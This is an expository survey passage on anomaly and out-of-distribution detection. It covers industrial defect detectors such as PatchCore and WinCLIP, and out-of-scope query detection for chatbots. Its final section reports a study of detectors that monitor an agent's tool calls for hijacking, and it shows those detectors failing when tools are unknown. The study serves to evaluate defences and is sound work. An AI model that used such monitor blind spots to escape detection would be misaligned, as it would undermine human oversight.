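Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced PatchCore, which applies nearest-neighbour scoring to small patches of an image:

1. Run each normal image through a network trained on ImageNet, and take the values from its middle layers. These form a grid with one vector for each patch. The last layers would lose fine detail and are more specialised for ImageNet's own classes.
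2. Average each vector with those around it, in a block of 3 × 3, so that small shifts in position matter less.
3. Store the vectors from all the normal images, then thin out the collection by repeatedly keeping the vector that is farthest from those already kept.
4. For a new image, measure the distance from each patch to the nearest stored patch. The largest of these distances is the image's score, after a small adjustment for stored patches that are themselves unusual.

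Using the largest distance makes the score sensitive to small defects. Suppose an image has 784 patches, of which 780 are at distance 1 from the memory and four, which cover a scratch, are at distance 5. The average distance is 1.02, almost the same as for a perfect item, but the largest is 5. The positions of the four patches also show an operator where to look.

According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), 200 to 300 images produce about 200,000 vectors. Most are redundant. When Roth and colleagues kept only 1%, AUROC fell from 99.1% to 99.0%, and the time per image fell from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds. A combination of three networks using larger images reached 99.6%, which left little room for improvement on MVTec AD. Five years later, PatchCore had the highest AUROC on MVTec AD among the methods compared in *Prior Availability in Industrial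 Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026).

PatchCore needs far more than one normal image, though. In *WinCLIP*, Jeong, Zou and colleagues (2023) ran it with a single image per product and got an average AUROC of 83.4%. The AUROC was 99.4% for bottles but 44.4% for screws, which is worse than chance. Bergmann and colleagues had photographed the screws at random angles, so one image probably shows too little of how a normal screw can look.

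### ICONIC-444, an industrial dataset with 3.1 million images

The machines that sort food or waste have a related problem: they have to recognise foreign objects among items that vary naturally. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, built a dataset for this purpose with 3.1 million images in 444 classes, 387 of them foods. (They also ran the comparison of 56 versions of ResNet-50 described earlier.)

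The team bought each material in bulk and fed it through a prototype sorting machine. A vibrating conveyor separated the objects and dropped them down a chute, and a camera photographed each one as it fell past a blue background. The team ran one class at a time, cleaned the machine after every run and photographed each object only once. Software then removed images of dust and of objects that touched. The team also trained classifiers on part of the data and used them to flag suspicious images in the rest for a person to check. For 53 of the classes, they damaged the items on purpose, for example by drilling holes in pasta.

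Even with data this clean, the 22 detectors they tested were unreliable. The tasks ranged from seven classes of almond product, with about 9,400 training images, to 324 foods, with about 292,000. GRAM, the runner-up in the ResNet-50 comparison, did best on average. With its threshold set to accept 95% of normal items, it also accepted 35.7% of foods from outside the task and 19.8% of non-food objects, such as glass and stones. Krumpl and colleagues argue that a real sorting plant cannot throw away 5% of its good product, but when the threshold was set to accept 99% of normal items, the two error rates rose to 54.6% and 36.9%.

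On the almond task, at the 95% threshold, GRAM accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts as normal. That task had almost forty times as many training images as a typical MVTec AD product, so a shortage of normal images is unlikely to be the main cause of these mistakes. As with the cats and dogs discussed earlier, the network may have learned to tell almond products apart without learning the features that distinguish an almond from a wood pellet.

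### WinCLIP: describing defects in words

With models trained on both images and text, people can describe a task in words instead of collecting images for it. The best known, CLIP, has one encoder for images and another for text. Its developers trained both on captioned images from the web, so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

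Jeong and colleagues used CLIP to build WinCLIP, which needs only the product's name:

1. Insert the name into seven phrases for a normal item, such as "flawless [product]", and four for a defective one, such as "damaged [product]".
2. Put each phrase into 22 templates, such as "a close-up photo of a [phrase]". This gives 154 descriptions of a normal item and 88 of a defective one.
3. Average the embeddings of each group, which leaves one vector for "normal" and one for "defective".
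4. Compute the image's similarity to both vectors, n for normal and a for defective. The score is e^(a/τ) / (e^(a/τ) + e^(n/τ)), where τ controls how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the result.
5. To locate the defect, repeat step 4 on small overlapping windows of the image, 32 and 48 pixels wide, and combine the scores of all the windows that cover a given pixel.

The description of defects was essential. When Jeong and colleagues scored images only by their similarity to "normal [product]", the AUROC on MVTec AD was 34.2%, well below chance. Adding "anomalous [product]" raised it to 74.0%, and the longer list of phrases raised it to 89.8%. The templates and several crops of each image raised it further, to 91.8%. PatchCore needs only normal examples, but its examples are photographs, which contain much more detail about a normal item than the word "normal" does.

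WinCLIP can also use a few normal images. It stores the embeddings of their patches and windows, scores a new image by the part least like anything stored, and averages that score with the one from the text. The normal images work somewhat like a prompt, since they change what the detector compares an input with but not the model's weights. The table gives AUROC on MVTec AD and on VisA, a harder benchmark of 12 products, including several circuit boards.

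| Normal images per product | WinCLIP, MVTec AD | PatchCore, MVTec AD | WinCLIP, VisA | PatchCore, VisA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | – | 78.1% | – |
| 1 | 93.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 79.9% |
| 2 | 94.4% | 86.3% | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.8% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Full training set | – | 99.6% | – | – |

With only words and no normal images, WinCLIP did better than PatchCore with four normal images on MVTec AD, but slightly worse than PatchCore with one on VisA. Neither WinCLIP without images nor PatchCore with so few came close to PatchCore with the full set, which ranks a random defective item below a random normal one 0.4% of the time, compared with 8.2% for WinCLIP.

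A reference image did not help with every product. One image of a transistor lowered WinCLIP's AUROC from 88.0% to 83.4%. The choice of image also mattered. With one randomly drawn image per product, the average AUROC on VisA had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across five draws. The standard deviation fell to 1.8 points with four images per product.

### Results in 2026

Recent methods need very few images. The table compares some of the best results from 2026 with older ones. *LUMIN* (2026) reports the results for UniADet, a detector that uses DINOv3 embeddings. *Deciding Without Pointing* (Lee, 2026) tests Clef-flash, a model that answers questions about images. The method in *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* (2026) compares patches without training on the product.

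| Method | Normal images per product | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinCLIP (2023) | 0 | 91.8% | 78.1% |
| Clef-flash | 0 | 92.4% | 84.7% |
| UniADet | 0 | 91.6% | 89.8% |
| *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* | 1 | 96.4% | 93.0% |
| *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* | 16 | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| PatchCore (2021) | Full training set | 99.6% | – |

Without product images, results on MVTec AD have hardly improved since 2023, though those on VisA have improved a lot. Adding a single image now improves results on that benchmark more than three years of work without images did, and sixteen images give results within a percentage point of PatchCore's with its full set. Results also depend less than they did on which single image is chosen, with the standard deviation on VisA down to about 0.3 percentage points. *Anchor and Adapt* (2026) takes another approach, using the sample images to adapt a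 model's prompts. It reached 90.3% on VisA with one image and 92.1% with four.

Methods that are given no example images of the product are usually called "zero-shot", but they can still use other inspection data. *AnomalyVFM* (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, 2026) points out that recent zero-shot methods usually train on the test set of one benchmark, including its defects, and are then evaluated on another. This is a form of Outlier Exposure in which the same collection of defects is used for every later product.

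AnomalyVFM replaces that collection with generated images. A language model supplied lists of 100 objects, 50 backgrounds and suitable defects for each object. An image generator then drew each object and redrew a small rectangle of it with a defect. Because the generator sometimes failed to add the defect, the method discarded any pair of before-and-after images whose embeddings were too similar. Fučka and colleagues trained an existing encoder on 10,000 of these images. Its average AUROC over nine inspection datasets was 94.1%, 3.3 percentage points above the best earlier zero-shot method. The same design reached 93.0% when trained on ordinary inspection data instead.

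These averages may overstate performance on new products. MVTec, the company behind MVTec AD, has since released MVTec AD 2, with eight harder inspection tasks and more than 8,000 images. Some of its test images were taken under lighting that may be missing from the training images. Clef-flash's AUROC fell from 92.4% on MVTec AD to 66.8% on MVTec AD 2, and for five of the eight products, Lee could not show that it did better than chance. Changed lighting can't fully explain the low scores, because WinCLIP reached only 54.8% on the images taken under regular lighting.

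Choosing a threshold is also hard for zero-shot detectors, and AUROC doesn't measure this difficulty. Clef-flash gives a probability that the item is defective, so the natural threshold is 50%. At that threshold it caught only 43.6% of defective items on MVTec AD. When Lee set the threshold using thirty normal images of each product, it caught 71.2% and wrongly flagged 3.6% of normal items. A factory that collects thirty images could also give them to a few-image detector, which would probably do better.

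A correct answer also doesn't mean that the model can show an operator where the defect is. Lee measured how well attention in Clef-flash's decision layers, which produce the probability, picked out the defective pixels. The AUROC was 39.1%, while always guessing the centre of the image gave 76.0%. Attention elsewhere in the model reached 86.3%, but only when the question was about defects.

### The test batch as its own reference

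Another way to avoid a stored sample of normal images is to compare the items in a batch with one another. If most of them are sound, the features they share must be normal, and a defect will stand out.

Suppose a batch has one photograph each of 100 parts of the same type, and three of the parts have the same scratch. For each patch of an image, a detector finds the closest matching patch in each of the other 99 images and takes the median distance. A scratched patch has a good match in only two of the other images, so its median distance is large, while a clean patch in the same place has a good match in 96 and a small median distance. The detector needs no earlier images or description of the product, and new lighting does no harm if it affects the whole batch equally.

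Suppose a worn tool has scratched 60 of the 100 parts. A scratched patch now has a good match in 59 other images and a clean patch in only 39, so the detector flags the sound parts and passes the scratched ones. A batch that mixes several products causes similar problems, and a single item leaves the detector with nothing to compare. Fučka and colleagues note that real batches often violate the assumptions such methods make about their contents. The approach therefore suits rare, unrelated defects. A factory that also wants to catch faults affecting a whole production run needs another reference.

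### Scoring an image against class names

Words can also replace training images when the task is to recognise objects from unknown classes. In 2022, Ming and colleagues proposed a method called MCM, which gives CLIP the names of the normal classes, such as "a photo of a soup". It computes the image's similarity s_i to each name and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(s_i/τ) / (the sum of e^(s_j/τ) over all the names).

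The detector flags the image if the largest share is low. This share is again the top-answer probability, but it comes from a classifier that someone built by typing a list.

The food classifier has three classes, soup, pizza and salad. A photograph of soup might have similarities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 to the three names. If τ is 0.05, dividing by τ gives 6.0, 4.4 and 4.0, whose exponentials are about 403, 81 and 55. The share for soup is 403/539, or 75%. A selfie might have similarities of 0.17, 0.16 and 0.15, which give exponentials of about 30, 25 and 20, and a largest share of 40%. Any threshold between 40% and 75% accepts the soup and flags the selfie.

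The shares depend only on the differences between the similarities, which is a weakness. An empty soup bowl might have similarities of 0.24, 0.16 and 0.14, each 0.06 lower than for the real soup. All three exponentials shrink by the same factor, so the share for soup is again 75%, and the detector accepts the bowl.

One remedy is to add names of things the image should not show. NegLabel, by Jiang and colleagues, takes such negative labels from WordNet, a large database of English words. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give its score as

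S(x) = sim(x, Y) / (sim(x, Y) + sim(x, Y⁻)),

where Y is the list of normal names, Y⁻ the list of negative ones, and sim adds up the image's similarities to a list. A low score means an abnormal image. Suppose the negative labels are "crockery" and "face", and we add up the same exponentials as before:

| Image | Total for normal names | Similarity to "crockery" | Similarity to "face" | Total for negative names | S(x) |
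|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 539 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 159 | 77% |
| Empty bowl | 162 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 509 | 24% |
| Selfie | 75 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 235 | 24% |

The empty bowl now scores as low as the selfie, but only because the list happened to include "crockery". A detector for general use therefore needs a long and varied list.

A language model can also suggest the extra names. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this. Birds, cars, foods and pets served in turn as the normal data, and photographs of plainly different subjects served as the abnormal data. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, MCM accepted 5.8% of abnormal ones on average. An earlier method that gets names from a language model accepted 1.7%, and the paper's own method, which also shows generated pictures to the model, accepted 1.4%.

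A simpler score, the highest similarity before it is converted into a share, did about as well without any extra names, letting through 1.6%. It avoids the problem with the empty bowl because the bowl's highest similarity is 0.24 and the soup's is 0.30. For far-OOD images like these, much of the benefit of extra names may therefore come from restoring information that MCM discards.

Near-OOD images are harder to detect. Li and colleagues explain that images fill the embedding space more densely than names do, so an image just outside a normal class is often closer to that class's name than to any negative label. They trained CLIP further on generated near-OOD images. For their own near-OOD tests, Xu and colleagues went back to using normal images. Their method picks the most typical photograph of each class and shows it to the model that suggests the names.

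### Asking a multimodal model

A model that takes in images and writes text can judge directly whether an image is normal. In *Reflexive Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2025) gave such models a photograph, the names of 200 ImageNet classes and the option "none of these classes". They asked for a confidence between 0 and 100 for every option, rescaled the answers to add up to 1, and used the highest value among the ImageNet classes as the score for how normal the image was.

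GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 88.5% over all the abnormal images, compared with 85.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 83.5% for a CLIP model and 73.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the hardest near-OOD collection, GPT-4o reached 81.4%. These figures cover only answers in the required format, which made up 85% of GPT-4o's answers. The models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models' performance.

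Kim and colleagues also noticed that the models tended not to give answers outside the listed classes, even though they could often recognise the object. They suggest that training on matching pairs of images and text may cause this. To counter it, they first ask the model to name some things similar to the object in the picture and some unlike it, then add those names to the list. This improved the results, though for GPT-4o mainly on near-OOD images. The added names work like negative labels, except that the model generates new ones for every image.

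### Defects that are hard to name

Some defects can be recognized only by comparison with a normal item. In MVTec AD, for example, an otherwise normal metal nut counts as defective if it is upside down, and a detector given only the word "nut" has no information about which side should face up. Jeong and colleagues list similar failures of WinCLIP when it is used without normal images, including a missing capacitor on a circuit board and missing text on a capsule. WinCLIP also missed very small defects and flagged harmless marks, such as acceptable scratches on a circuit board.

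*MVTec LOCO AD*, another dataset from the same company, separates these cases. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023) explains that its structural anomalies are physical defects such as dents, while its logical anomalies break a rule, such as when a part is missing or in the wrong place. Clef-flash's AUROC was 71.0% for structural anomalies and 46.6% for logical ones. When Lee added one sentence to the question to describe what a normal item contains, the AUROC for logical anomalies rose to 70.5%, so a written description can convey some of these rules. But with that sentence added, the model flagged sound items almost as often as faulty ones at the default threshold.

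Naming the likely defects helps only a little. When Jeong and colleagues added specific phrases such as "missing part" for one of VisA's circuit boards, WinCLIP's AUROC rose from 51.2% to 56.5%. The zero-shot method in *Relation-Aware Evidence Routing and Confidence-Guided Adaptation for Zero-Shot Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) reached 67.1% on the same board, compared with 98.6% on chewing gum. A list of known defects also doesn't help detect unexpected ones, which are a major reason to use an anomaly detector.

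### Ambiguous names

A name can also be ambiguous. MVTec AD includes both hazelnuts and metal nuts, and "a damaged nut" could describe either. A longer name solves that problem, but what counts as a defect may still be unclear. Jeong and colleagues give the example of a hole in cloth, which is a defect in ordinary clothes but intended in distressed ones. A description can state which kind a factory makes. The maximum acceptable size of a scratch is much harder to describe, but a set of accepted items shows it directly.

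Another risk is that negative labels can overlap with the normal classes. Krumpl and colleagues found an example in a common ImageNet test, where "hayfield" counts as abnormal although "hay" is a normal class. A detector with "hayfield" among its negative labels would tend to reject good pictures of hay. The exact wording of a question, however, may matter little. When Lee rephrased the question about defects, Clef-flash's AUROC on MVTec AD varied by only 0.6 percentage points.

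### Unknown classes that the model already knows

A model trained on much of the web has seen most kinds of everyday object. Kim and colleagues therefore define an abnormal image as one whose correct name is missing from the user's list, whether or not the model has seen such objects before. Under this definition, a detector can legitimately use knowledge of the abnormal classes. NegLabel depends on this knowledge, since the label "crockery" helps only if CLIP can recognise crockery.

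Test images familiar from pretraining can still inflate results, as with the frozen encoders discussed earlier. Krumpl and colleagues warn about a popular test set of abnormal images drawn from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet that developers often use for pretraining. Methods that rely on names also have trouble with unfamiliar inputs, because a contaminant on a sorting line, or a fault in a part that only one company makes, may have no common name.

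Lee tried to find out whether Clef-flash had been trained on MVTec AD. If it had, its lead over WinCLIP should shrink on the newer benchmark, MVTec AD 2. The lead grew by 9.9 percentage points, but this is weak evidence that Clef-flash hadn't been trained on MVTec AD, because WinCLIP was close to chance on MVTec AD 2 and Clef-flash could have been trained on that benchmark too. MVTec keeps the labels for part of the MVTec AD 2 test set secret, which makes it harder to tune a detector to them. A model can still learn what the products look like, because the company also publishes normal training images of each one.

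## Chatbots with a fixed remit

The developers of a travel company's assistant must specify which questions it should answer. Traditionally, they list its intents (the kinds of request it can handle, such as changing a booking) and collect example queries for each. A query that fits no intent is out of scope. Many such queries are near-OOD, because users who only partly know what an assistant can do tend to ask for something similar to what it handles.

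### What a corpus of queries costs

CLINC150, the best-known benchmark for this task, shows how much work the collecting takes. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, describe how they built it:

1. They asked crowd workers to write questions and commands for an artificial assistant on various topics, then sorted the results by hand into 150 intents in ten domains, such as banking and travel.
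2. They set further writing tasks until every intent had 150 queries, of which 100 were for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. This came to 22,500 in-scope queries.
3. They gathered 1,200 out-of-scope queries. Some were workers' mistakes, written for one intent but matching none. Others came from prompts based on topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia.

The workers received $0.20 per task, so at one query per task the in-scope queries would have cost about $4,500. Only about 69% of the queries written to be out of scope actually were, and it was harder to hire people to find the rest, because they had to know all 150 intents.

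A team with its own product has to repeat all of this for its own intents. Larson and colleagues consider 100 training queries per intent realistic on a limited budget, so an assistant with 30 intents would need 3,000. Before launch, the team has no users, so the corpus contains guesses about what they will ask. Each feature added after launch requires new examples and another check of the old out-of-scope ones. For example, "Create a contact labeled mom" is out of scope in CLINC150, but it would be in scope for an assistant that gained an address book.

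In 2019 even this much data was not enough for a model to recognise out-of-scope queries reliably. The language model BERT, trained on the full set with 100 out-of-scope examples, chose the right intent for 96.9% of in-scope queries but recognised only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. With 250 out-of-scope examples it recognised 59.2%. Larson and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to decide only whether a query was in scope, adding 14,750 sentences from Wikipedia to the 250 out-of-scope examples. It recognised 40.4% of out-of-scope queries, perhaps because encyclopedia sentences are so unlike requests to an assistant.

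### Corpora written by a language model

A language model can write the queries instead, much as it can write synthetic outliers. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, did this at Singapore's Government Technology Agency for assistants that have no users yet. They start from the system prompt, the developer's written instructions to the model, which usually describe what the assistant is for. Their detector takes the system prompt and the user's question as input and outputs the probability that the question is off-topic. Because the system prompt specifies the task, the detector can score the same question differently for a travel company and a bank.

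To train it, they had GPT-4o invent system prompts and write on-topic and off-topic questions for each. This produced more than two million pairs, of which the experiments mainly used about 17,000. The table compares the better of their two trained models with some alternatives on held-out pairs.

| Method | AUROC | Off-topic questions caught | Flagged questions that were off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
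| Trained detector | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to label each question | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Nearest neighbours among six example questions | 90% | 63% | 94% |
| Similarity of the question to the system prompt | 89% | 42% | 97% |

GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test questions, so these results may overstate performance. On questions written by Llama 3.1, the trained detector still caught 94%. That is somewhat reassuring, but different language models may write similar user questions. Chua and colleagues also paired prompts from three collections of harmful requests with random system prompts, and their two models flagged between 74% and 99% of the prompts. These collections contain few acceptable requests, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored higher.

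The agency has used the detector internally since September 2024, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for real users' questions. It warns that real use might differ significantly from the synthetic data, and recommends retraining on real queries once they arrive. It also notes that organisations often adjust the threshold in pilot tests with real users. Organisations using this method therefore still need to collect real queries, but they can do so later.

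Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, used generated queries for one assistant at a time. Their detector looks inside a restricted assistant's language model for signs that a request breaks the assistant's rules. For an assistant that only discusses recipes, they gave the rules to another model, Qwen3-Max, and had it write 500 permitted queries. They discarded any that the assistant refused to answer and used 100 of the rest to set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. On the remaining queries, the false-alarm rate was 0.85% with Llama 3.1 as the assistant's model and 2.68% with the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models. The 2.68% isn't surprising, because 1% of 100 queries is a single query, so the threshold depends on the one or two highest scores.

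Wang and colleagues also needed 30 pairs of permitted and forbidden queries to fit the detector. The false-alarm rate stayed between 0.85% and 1.02% whichever of three language models wrote the permitted queries. None of the queries in these pairs came from users either. The forbidden ones came from public datasets, and Wang and colleagues kept only those that the assistant refused. This removed every forbidden query that the assistant had wrongly answered, and those are likely to be the borderline cases that are hardest to detect.

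### Cosine distance on large language models

A team with a few real queries can use them to detect out-of-distribution queries fairly well. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, scored queries by cosine distance, which measures how much the direction of a query's embedding differs from those of stored normal examples. If the detector uses the closest stored example, it ranks queries exactly as the nearest-neighbour detector does with k = 1 and embeddings scaled to length 1.

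One study used the banking queries from CLINC150, treating half the intents as in-distribution and the other half as OOD, and did the same with the travel queries. With the largest LLaMA model (65 billion weights) and no fine-tuning, cosine distance reached an AUROC of 95.6% on banking and 97.6% on travel. With the smallest (7 billion), it reached 89.1% and 88.7%. On far-OOD text, all four model sizes reached at least 99%.

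The table shows the results of fine-tuning the smallest model on a few queries per intent and giving the detectors equally few stored examples.

| Queries per intent | Cosine, banking | Cosine, travel | Mahalanobis, banking | Mahalanobis, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 91.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 86.3% | 89.7% |
| 10 | 96.8% | 98.2% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| All | 96.4% | 97.8% | 95.8% | 98.0% |

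A domain of CLINC150 has about 15 intents, so the first row needs only seven or eight stored queries. Mahalanobis distance fails there because a single example gives no information about the spread of a class. The assistant itself would hardly work with so little data, since the model classified only 59% of banking queries and 53% of travel queries correctly. Eight queries are also too few to set a reliable threshold.

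Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to how the embeddings are spread out. The average cosine similarity between two CLINC150 queries was 0.47 in LLaMA, but 0.999 in RoBERTa, an older and smaller model whose embeddings all point in nearly the same direction. This can explain only part of LLaMA's advantage. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for the spread of the embeddings, so their pointing in similar directions shouldn't affect it much. Yet with fine-tuned models and all the banking data, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 82.1% with RoBERTa and 95.8% with LLaMA. The larger model's embeddings probably also contain more of the information that separates one banking request from another.

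### A fine-tuned model in place of the corpus

Fine-tuning a language model on in-scope text changes its weights, and those changes are themselves a record of what is in scope. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, read that record by comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

1. Give the text x to both models. At each word, a model assigns a probability to that word given the words before it.
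2. Multiply the probabilities for each model. This gives the likelihood of the whole text, p_base(x) or p_tuned(x).
3. Compute the score S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x), and flag the text if the score is high.

Suppose a travel company has fine-tuned a model on its customers' requests, and a user writes "change my flight date". The two models might assign these probabilities:

| Word | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Base ÷ fine-tuned |
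|---|---|---|---|
| change | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| my | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| flight | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| date | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Whole request | 0.0000001 | 0.00016 | 0.000625 |

Fine-tuning has made this request 1,600 times as likely, so its score is 0.000625. For "change my account password", each model gives the first two words the same probabilities as before. The base model might give "account" 0.02 and "password" 0.1, and the fine-tuned model 0.002 and 0.05. The request then has a likelihood of 0.0000004 under both models, so its score is 1. Any threshold between 0.000625 and 1 separates the two requests.

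The fine-tuned model's likelihood alone would be less dependable. If the user writes "change my flight date to Friday morning" and the fine-tuned model gives each of the three extra words a probability of 0.1, the likelihood falls to 0.00000016, which makes this request look more abnormal than the one about the password. If the base model gives the extra words 0.05 each, the ratio falls to about 0.00008 and the request still counts as normal. The effect of the extra length largely cancels in the ratio, as general statistics did in the DNA example.

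Using the base model in the Neyman–Pearson ratio assumes that abnormal inputs are ordinary human language. This assumption fits most questions meant for another service, but it fits spam text messages less well because they often contain deliberate misspellings. With a model fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, the ratio had an AUROC of 86.6% for such spam, while likelihood alone had 96.0%. On a collection of emails from the company Enron, the ratio did better, with 99.1% compared with 72.1% for likelihood.

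The ratio, computed with Llama 2, separated online newsgroup posts (the normal data) almost perfectly from film reviews and several other kinds of far-OOD text. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.8% when the abnormal texts were single sentences from reviews, because those sentences were much shorter than the posts. The next table gives near-OOD results for requests to assistants, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The last column shows a method by Podolskiy and colleagues (2021) that uses Mahalanobis distance and intent labels.

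| Normal data | Normal intents | Likelihood | Ratio | Method with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 13 | 96.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| SNIPS | 5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 82.1% | 91.7% | 98.2% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more on CLINC150 because it has so many intents. The ratio reached 91.7% there, barely above the 90% that frozen encoders reached on the same kind of test. Fine-tuning a model just to compute the ratio may therefore not be worth the effort. The method makes more sense for a team that already has a fine-tuned model. It can discard its corpus, or may never have had one if it downloaded the model, but it still needs some in-scope text to set a threshold.

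Question answering gave much less consistent results. Zhang and colleagues had a fine-tuned model answer each question and computed four ratios: for the question, for the answer, for both together, and for the answer given the question. They used one Llama 2 model specialised in maths and another in law. The table shows the AUROC for three sources of general questions.

| Specialism | Abnormal questions | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
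|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 21.4% | 63.8% | 65.3% | 73.9% |
| Maths | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 13.0% | 61.4% | 63.6% | 75.1% |
| Maths | PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 96.8% | 92.1% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Law | SQuAD | 24.6% | 90.8% | 20.5% | 39.2% |
| Law | BoolQ | 38.7% | 88.8% | 26.9% | 13.1% |
| Law | PIQA | 92.4% | 99.2% | 85.4% | 0.5% |

The best ratio for the maths model was the worst for the law model on two of the three sources, so choosing between the ratios would require abnormal questions. Zhang and colleagues favour the ratio for the answer, which stays above chance throughout the table, although its AUROC fell to 49.6% in another test with a larger maths model and simpler maths problems. They argue that short questions contain too little information for the first ratio to work. That would explain an AUROC near 50% but not one of 13%,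 which means the ratio ranks most pairs the wrong way round. Using the answer also requires the system to generate a full answer before it can reject the question.

### Listing the intents in a prompt

The simplest substitute for a corpus is a list of intents that a general language model can read. In *Beyond the Known* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT received such a list, or a few examples of each intent, and did poorly when the list was long. Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, repeated the test with GPT-4o. They presented each intent as a tool identified only by its name, and added a "fallback" tool for everything else. The model had to call exactly one tool.

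Half the intents in each dataset were normal and half abnormal. Three of the datasets came from real applications in banking, insurance and telecommunications, so this is one of the few tests on what customers actually asked. The table gives F1 for out-of-scope queries, a kind of average of the share caught and the share of rejections that were correct. The small classifier rejects a query when its confidence is below 90%. In the last column, the small classifier proposes an intent, and GPT-4o accepts or rejects it after seeing examples of that intent and of the next two candidates.

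| Queries | Small classifier | GPT-4o, names only | GPT-4o, up to 10 examples per intent | Classifier, then GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 70.4% | 84.5% | 90.6% | 95.7% |
| BANKING77 | 61.1% | 71.6% | 68.9% | 80.2% |
| DSTC Finance | 84.2% | 90.4% | 94.5% | 94.7% |
| Real bank | 79.1% | 77.5% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Real insurer | 79.4% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 88.5% |
| Real telecoms company | 79.1% | 85.4% | 81.3% | 88.3% |

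Names alone gave a clear improvement on the public datasets but not on the real bank's queries, where the small classifier did slightly better. A name such as "card issue" doesn't show which queries fall outside the intent, and Sali and Toraman suspect that some of the real names were poor. Examples fix part of this problem. The combined method was best or close to best on every dataset, even though the insurer and the telecoms company had only about five training queries per intent.

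Detection still got worse as the list of intents grew. On CLINC150, Sali and Toraman kept the out-of-scope queries fixed and raised the number of normal intents from 37 to 112. F1 for separating in-scope from out-of-scope queries fell from 87.6% to 78.6% with intent names only, and from 97.4% to 93.3% with a version of the combined method. Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) had also found, in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, that performance depends on the number of intents and how broad each one is. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o, especially with names alone.

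Changing a prompt's wording has a similar effect to changing a numerical threshold. When Sali and Toraman reworded the prompt to encourage more suspicion, the share of out-of-scope queries that the combined method caught on BANKING77 rose from 62.7% to 84.0%, but its F1 on in-scope queries fell from 93.0% to 89.7%. A developer still needs example queries to measure this trade-off for a given wording. Calling a large model for every query is also slow and expensive, so *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses one only when a small classifier is uncertain.

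### New tasks and new tools

Many assistants now call tools, such as a mail client or a payment service, as well as answer questions, and the set of tools changes as the product develops. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measures which changes break detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls and judge whether someone other than the user has taken control of the agent. The detectors learned from both normal and hijacked sessions, so they had more reference data than most OOD detectors. The sessions were synthetic and covered five domains with 103 tools.

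New tasks did little harm to the detectors' performance. On 35 tasks that were missing from the training data but used the same tools, one detector's AUROC rose by 2.3 percentage points and another's fell by 2.0, though neither change was distinguishable from zero.

The results were different for new tools. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of more and more tools at test time, so the detectors treated them as unknown. The table compares the results when every tool was known and when none was. The threshold was chosen on the training data, where it caught 80% of hijacked sessions. False alarms are the share of other sessions that the detectors flagged.

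| What the detector uses | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False alarms, all known | False alarms, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as the number of calls | 83.0% | 83.0% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and a count of calls to each tool | 87.9% | 78.7% | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Behaviour and the sequence of tools | 93.6% | 67.4% | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The ranking of the three detectors reversed completely. The change was gradual, and by the time about half of the calls went to unknown tools, counting tools was no better than using behaviour alone. The sequence detector represents every unknown tool with the same placeholder, which never occurred in training, so its weights for the placeholder were meaningless.

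Abbasi and colleagues therefore tried a simple fix, replacing a random 20% of tool names with the placeholder during training. With no known tools, this raised the sequence detector's AUROC from 67.4% to 79.4%. With all tools known, the detector did as well as before. Its false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

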